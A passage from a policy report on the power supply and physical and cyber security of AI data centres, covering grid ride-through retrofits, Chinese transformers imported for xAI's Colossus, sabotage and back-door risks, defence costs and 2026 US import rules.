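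Raising a battery UPS's dip counter from three to six may need only new settings and a test. A rotary UPS that relies on staff to return its load would need new controls, or perhaps replacement, to restore demand within two seconds. Chillers are also difficult because their motors may need minutes to restart, and a dense AI hall can overheat in that time. PJM's cooling allowance lets the chillers disconnect but does not prevent the overheating.

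Operators can also fairly object to paying for changes to equipment that met the rules when they installed it. The September draft does not estimate the cost, though PJM says it is exploring extensions and more flexibility for existing sites. For an AI site, the largest expense could be the interruption. If engineers had to shut down every hall for one day to change and test its equipment, a gigawatt of computing would lose about $14 million in hardware value. A developer could avoid most of that loss by doing the work one hall at a time during planned maintenance.

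These costs are a good argument for giving older sites time to comply, but a weak one for exempting them permanently, as Texas does. PJM already serves around 10 GW of large computational load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. Even if all the new sites could ride through a fault, the existing 10 GW would be enough to repeat the July event.

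## Chinese-made transformers at Colossus and the threat of sabotage

As well as accidental disconnections like the one in Virginia, data centres face the risk that an attacker will shut them down. The equipment shortage increases this risk because developers in a hurry buy from suppliers that utilities avoid, and a damaged transformer can take years to replace.

### What the customs records show

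From October 2024, an xAI affiliate called CTC Property imported at least eight shipments of transformers from China. The cargo weighed 2,218 metric tons and came in 1,069 packages. The newsletter Oligarch Watch found the shipments in US customs data, and Popular Information republished its report as *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*. xAI did not respond to a request for comment, but its link to CTC Property is well documented. Pallone (2026), a congressman's letter to Elon Musk, cites the construction permit that the Memphis health authority issued to CTC Property in July 2025.

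The records list some of the transformers as above 10 MVA and others as between 0.65 and 10 MVA. These ranges match customs tariff classes, so they give only a rough idea of size. A 3 MVA pad-mounted transformer typically weighs about 7 tonnes. If the whole cargo consisted of these, there would be around 320, with a total capacity of about 950 MVA. There could also have been fewer, larger transformers. The average package weighed only 2 tonnes, so many packages probably held radiators and other parts.

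The published details do not show who made the transformers, what electronics came with them or where xAI installed them, and they contain no evidence of tampering. xAI also bought transformers from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean company, so the Chinese share of its total is unknown.

Other developers have also bought Chinese transformers. Ben Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Latitude Media that US imports of large Chinese transformers had quadrupled since 2023 as demand from data centres grew. SolarQuarter (2026) reported him as saying that utilities had largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier federal order in 2020, while some data centres had turned to them for faster delivery.

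China's direct share of all US transformer imports nevertheless fell from 27% in 2020 to 10% in 2025, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America. The coalition, which campaigns for American manufacturing, thinks this diversification exists only "on paper". The two trends are compatible because large transformers are a small part of the market and imports of them from China started from a low base.

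### Which parts could contain a back door

A back door is a hidden way to control or spy on a system. A transformer's core and windings can't contain one in the usual sense, because they are steel, copper and insulation, and they run no software and can't receive commands. A hostile manufacturer could build in a weakness, but it would have little control over when the transformer failed.

The equipment attached to a large transformer is more exposed. Sensors give early warning of a fault by measuring the temperature and the gases dissolved in the oil. A tap changer, often run by an electronic controller, adjusts the output voltage by changing how many turns of a winding are in use. Protection relays, usually in a separate cabinet, detect faults and trip the circuit breakers to disconnect the transformer. All of these devices may contain processors and connect to a network. An attacker who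 controlled them could hide a warning, set the wrong voltage or cut off the transformer's supply.

Many small transformers have none of this. A pad-mounted unit often has mechanical gauges and a tap switch that a worker sets by hand with the power off. Much of what CTC Property imported may therefore contain no electronics. Buyers of large transformers can also choose relays and monitors from a different manufacturer.

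Conversely, a transformer from a trusted country can carry a Chinese monitor, so the country where a transformer was built is a poor guide to its risk. Krejsa's Carnegie Mellon paper *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* suggests that the US might tolerate Chinese dominance in "dumb" commodity components while seeking more influence over digital ones such as batteries.

Popular Information warns of espionage as well as sabotage. But a transformer carries power rather than data, so a hidden sensor in one would probably reveal little beyond how much electricity the site uses. Outsiders already estimate that from satellite images and permits.

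### How strong the evidence is

In 2019, US authorities seized a Chinese transformer that was on its way to a substation in Colorado. The Wall Street Journal reported the following year that it had gone to Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the government. Officials have never disclosed why they took it or what they found. The seizure shows that they were suspicious, but their silence could mean either that they found something and kept it secret or that they found nothing. A 2021 report by the Director of National Intelligence called Chinese transformers a "cyber vulnerability risk", which is a judgement about what could happen.

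The evidence is better for inverters and batteries than for transformers. An inverter converts direct current from a battery or solar panel into alternating current, and it needs software to work. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take imported equipment apart had found communication devices not listed in the product documents, including cellular radios in some Chinese batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices were found, and the report did not concern transformers. An undocumented radio could be a back door, or it could be a maintenance part that the manufacturer failed to list.

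China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed stretching the concept of national security to smear the country's infrastructure achievements. Its objection was general and did not explain the radios.

The strongest claim about transformers, that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers", has the weakest support. It comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025), a report by two brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The report identifies no transformer, device or investigator, and the claim appears to rest on a story from CBN News, a Christian broadcaster. The claim may refer to the transformer seized in 2019, in which case it would not be separate evidence.

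Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers, but most of their sources are anonymous and they redacted many details. They also told TIME about an attempted attack on an unnamed component that could have closed an AI data centre for months, but Perrigo reports no independent confirmation in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

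No established outlet has reported a data centre disabled through a back door in its electrical equipment. But the lack of reported incidents is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker with such access might save it for a war. Using it once would prompt other owners to search their own equipment for back doors.

The evidence that Chinese hackers have entered American utilities through ordinary computer networks is much firmer. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, describes one such group, Volt Typhoon. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them during a conflict over Taiwan. The group spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility. Beijing publicly denies responsibility, but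 the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a secret meeting, Chinese officials had acknowledged a role in the intrusions. These intrusions did not depend on Chinese transformers, so replacing the transformers would not have stopped them.

### A cheap attack and a long repair

Physical sabotage requires no back door. Harris and Harris estimate that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. The $20,000 figure comes from a former special forces operator, and the repair time from the security chief of the data centre they visited, who guessed "A year? Six months at least."

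Outsiders can't check the estimate because Harris and Harris, for good reason, withheld the component and the method. The cost seems to cover only materials, not training or planning. Still, the repair time is plausible for a site with no spare that has to order a large transformer.

The $2 billion is what the site cost to build, so it overstates the loss. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would have about 53 MW of computing. Its hardware would lose roughly $720,000 in value each day it sat idle.

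| Time to replace | Loss in hardware value |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks, with a spare available | $20 million |
| 6 months | $130 million |
| 128 weeks, the average wait in 2025 | $645 million |

The same damage costs over 30 times as much in the last case as in the first. In practice, if the operator could find another site with power, it would move the chips there long before 128 weeks had passed. Lost revenue would add to all three figures.

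A data centre developer that owns one substation lacks the spare equipment and crews that a utility has for repairs after an attack. In December 2022, attackers damaged two substations on the public grid in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers, the Associated Press reported. Duke Energy, which had access to other equipment and crews, restored service in four days.

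China could also prolong a repair by delaying replacement parts, so dependence on its factories is a risk even if every machine they export is harmless. Harris and Harris predict that waits for Chinese transformers and generators will "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own AI projects. Deliberate delays would be almost impossible to verify because waits have already grown for ordinary reasons, and Harris and Harris concede that buyers would probably blame high demand.

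### Control systems and remote access

A data centre that generates its own power takes on the security problems of a power station. Small, rugged computers called industrial controllers start the turbines, open fuel valves and switch breakers, and others run the pumps and chillers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a further layer of software that operators use to manage power and capacity across the whole site.

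Manufacturers of turbines, batteries and UPS systems often connect to their machines remotely to diagnose faults and install updates. This is convenient for a developer with little experience of running power plants. But anyone who took over this access could reach every machine the manufacturer connects to, perhaps at several sites.

Spare turbines offer little protection if they use the same software as the rest of the site's turbines and accept updates from the same manufacturer. One bad update could stop them all together, as a broken gas pipeline could. A mistake by the manufacturer could have the same effect as an attack.

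Buying equipment from a country other than China is not enough to make it safe. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard interfered with controllers at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the system by hand, according to American Security Project and a US government advisory. The controllers came from Unitronics, an Israeli company. Staff at a liquid-cooled AI site might not have time to take over by hand, because the chips can overheat within minutes.

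Federal oversight of these systems is thin. Krejsa, citing a 2019 government audit, says that 10–20% of the US electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. NERC's security standards probably do not cover an off-grid campus, for the same reason that its other rules do not. Data centres are also not one of the 16 sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure, so no single agency is responsible for their security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres.

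People with legitimate access are another concern. The American Security Project notes that federal rules do not require background checks for everyone who works in AI data centres. In July 2025, xAI sued a technician, a former subcontractor, for allegedly taking and sharing unauthorised photographs of Colossus. xAI's lawyers suggested a larger plot, but the published allegations do not include damage.

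### Sites built abroad for their power

A shortage of power at home can also lead developers to build in less secure places. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and considers those sites especially vulnerable. Lee makes a similar point about countries with cheap energy and land, such as those in Southeast Asia. A foreign government may control the site's electricity supplier, and local staff and contractors may be harder to vet.

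Data centres can also be attacked directly. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted US military and intelligence work. According to Ars Technica, a data centre developer later paused its projects in the Middle East.

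Spare transformers would not protect a site from repeated strikes, so its owner would need computing capacity elsewhere. Few companies could afford to duplicate a whole site, but an owner could keep its most important services ready to move and accept losing the rest. American Security Project also notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned sites abroad. OpenAI's Stargate programme has sites active or planned in countries including Norway and Japan.

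### What defences cost

| Defence | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare 300 MVA transformer | About $9–10.5 million at recent European prices | Probably 2–3 years to obtain | May not fit another site |
| Physical barriers | Low for the simplest, according to Harris and Harris | Little, if part of the original design | Do not stop insiders |
| Separate control network | Extra equipment and on-site staff | Slower repairs when the manufacturer has to send an engineer | Fails if someone later adds a connection |
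| Inspection of components | Specialist labour | Days or weeks | Can miss a well-hidden device |
| Trusted suppliers | Often a higher price | Potentially months or years | May use Chinese parts |

A spare transformer is cheap for a large campus. With its single spare, the 1 GW campus in the earlier example could still carry 855 MW after losing two transformers. Assuming a PUE of 1.2, the 145 MW shortage would idle about 120 MW of computing, worth $1.7 million a day. A second spare would pay for itself if it prevented about six days of that shortage. It should stand well away from the other transformers so that one attack or fire could not destroy them all.

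Separating the control network from the internet and the office network makes remote attacks much harder. The site can use a one-way link, which sends readings out to the manufacturer but lets no commands back in. But the manufacturer can then no longer fix faults remotely. A developer racing to open a site may be tempted to leave remote access in place, and a later retrofit could mean shutting down equipment already in use.

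US experts found the undocumented radios by taking equipment apart, so inspection evidently works in some cases. Harris and Harris argue that it is inadequate against a government that controls much of the supply chain. One former intelligence official told them that only full control, from mining the minerals to installing every component, would guarantee security. No large AI site could meet that standard soon. For transformers, it is more practical to have a trusted company supply the monitors and relays, so that the Chinese manufacturer supplies mostly passive parts.

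Refusing Chinese transformers altogether may cost far more. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus drew about 140 MW, so the hardware there would have lost roughly $350 million in value if it had sat idle for six months. Even if waiting six months for another supplier had removed all risk of a six-month shutdown, the wait would have cost xAI about as much as the shutdown, so it would have made financial sense only if sabotage was almost certain.

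That calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. The Pentagon uses Grok, and an attacker would probably strike when losing it would do the most damage. IAPS argues that companies underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach. This is a reason for governments to set rules, or to pay for protection that a company would not buy on its own.

The American Security Project estimates that physical and cyber defences will need an extra $2 billion or more by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion for more computing. Its source for the $2 billion is a general guide to data centre costs, so the estimate is very rough, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the sites.

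### US import rules

The main federal measure is an executive order that President Trump signed on 26 August 2026. The Federal Register numbers it 14421, though several law firms call it 14420. It lets the Energy Department block a purchase of foreign-made grid equipment if the purchase poses an undue risk and the equipment, its software or its maintenance is linked to China or another listed country. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists substation transformers, batteries, backup generators and control systems among the equipment covered.

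| Measure | What it targets | Basis for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, August 2026 | Equipment in grid substations, control rooms and power stations | Foreign link and undue risk |
| Federal Communications Commission action on inverters, 2026 | Foreign-made inverters that work with the grid and can communicate remotely | Place of production and function |
| Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, Texas | Critical infrastructure, including the grid | Mainly remote access |

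The order has not yet barred any particular product. The Energy Department's rules are due by 24 December 2026, and the department must make specific decisions before it can enforce anything, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026). But another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that the order already applies to purchases begun after 26 August and that the department could rule on an individual purchase before the rules appear. Trump's similar order of 2020 led to only one prohibition, which the Biden administration revoked.

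It is unclear whether the order covers a data centre's own equipment. Boucher first read it as stopping at the substation transformer. The text excludes local distribution, which probably leaves out most pad-mounted units. It does include UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure", but data centres are not a designated critical infrastructure sector of their own. The operator of an off-grid campus could also argue that its power plant is not part of the grid. If that argument succeeded, the rules would not cover some of the largest new sites.

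The Energy Department can also impose conditions on equipment installed before the order, including requiring owners to remove it. The department must first consider reliability and whether secure replacements are available. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) explains that the department has asked companies about alternatives, such as isolating equipment on its own network, restricting access, replacing its software and holding spares. The Department of Energy (2026) promised clear guidance on existing equipment and new purchases.

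Those alternatives make more sense than removing transformers in bulk, which could idle some of the data centres it is meant to protect. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the supply of power transformers is 15% short of demand in 2026, and Boucher warns that removing units already in service would make the shortage worse.

Industry groups support the order's aim but object to its design. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports their view that restrictions should depend on what equipment does, not where it comes from. Manufacturers wanted clearer rules for software, whose country of origin can be hard to determine, according to *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect compliance to make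 projects slower and more expensive. Manufacturers and developers have an interest in looser rules, but their argument about function fits the evidence, because a passive Chinese transformer is less exposed to remote attack than a networked controller from anywhere.

The restriction on inverters is closer to what they want. It followed a government finding in July that foreign inverters create a dependence on imports and a risk of remote attack, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. In August, the Federal Communications Commission narrowed the restriction to inverters that work with the grid and can communicate remotely, whether by wire or wirelessly, and exempted inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Texas law also focuses on remote access, and Morgan Lewis (2026) considers the executive order broader because it can restrict the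 equipment itself.

The commission has also been drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data inside data centres, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). The ban would not affect power equipment.

### Power equipment in AI companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. Popular Information found that xAI's framework had no procedures for supply chain security, while those of Anthropic and OpenAI did. It cited no provision in either rival's framework that covers transformers or generators. Procedures for vetting chips or software would not have affected a purchase of transformers like xAI's.

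In a July 2025 policy report, Anthropic warned that imported components expose AI developers to sudden interruptions in supply, and that "backdoors" turn up periodically in Chinese energy equipment. It argued for government action in the report but made no commitment about its own suppliers.

Anthropic now rents computing at both Colossus sites. If xAI installed the Chinese transformers there, Anthropic's models may depend on the kind of equipment the company warned about. A framework that covers only a company's own purchases would not apply to these transformers, since the landlord chooses them. It is unclear whether Anthropic asked about them before signing the contract.
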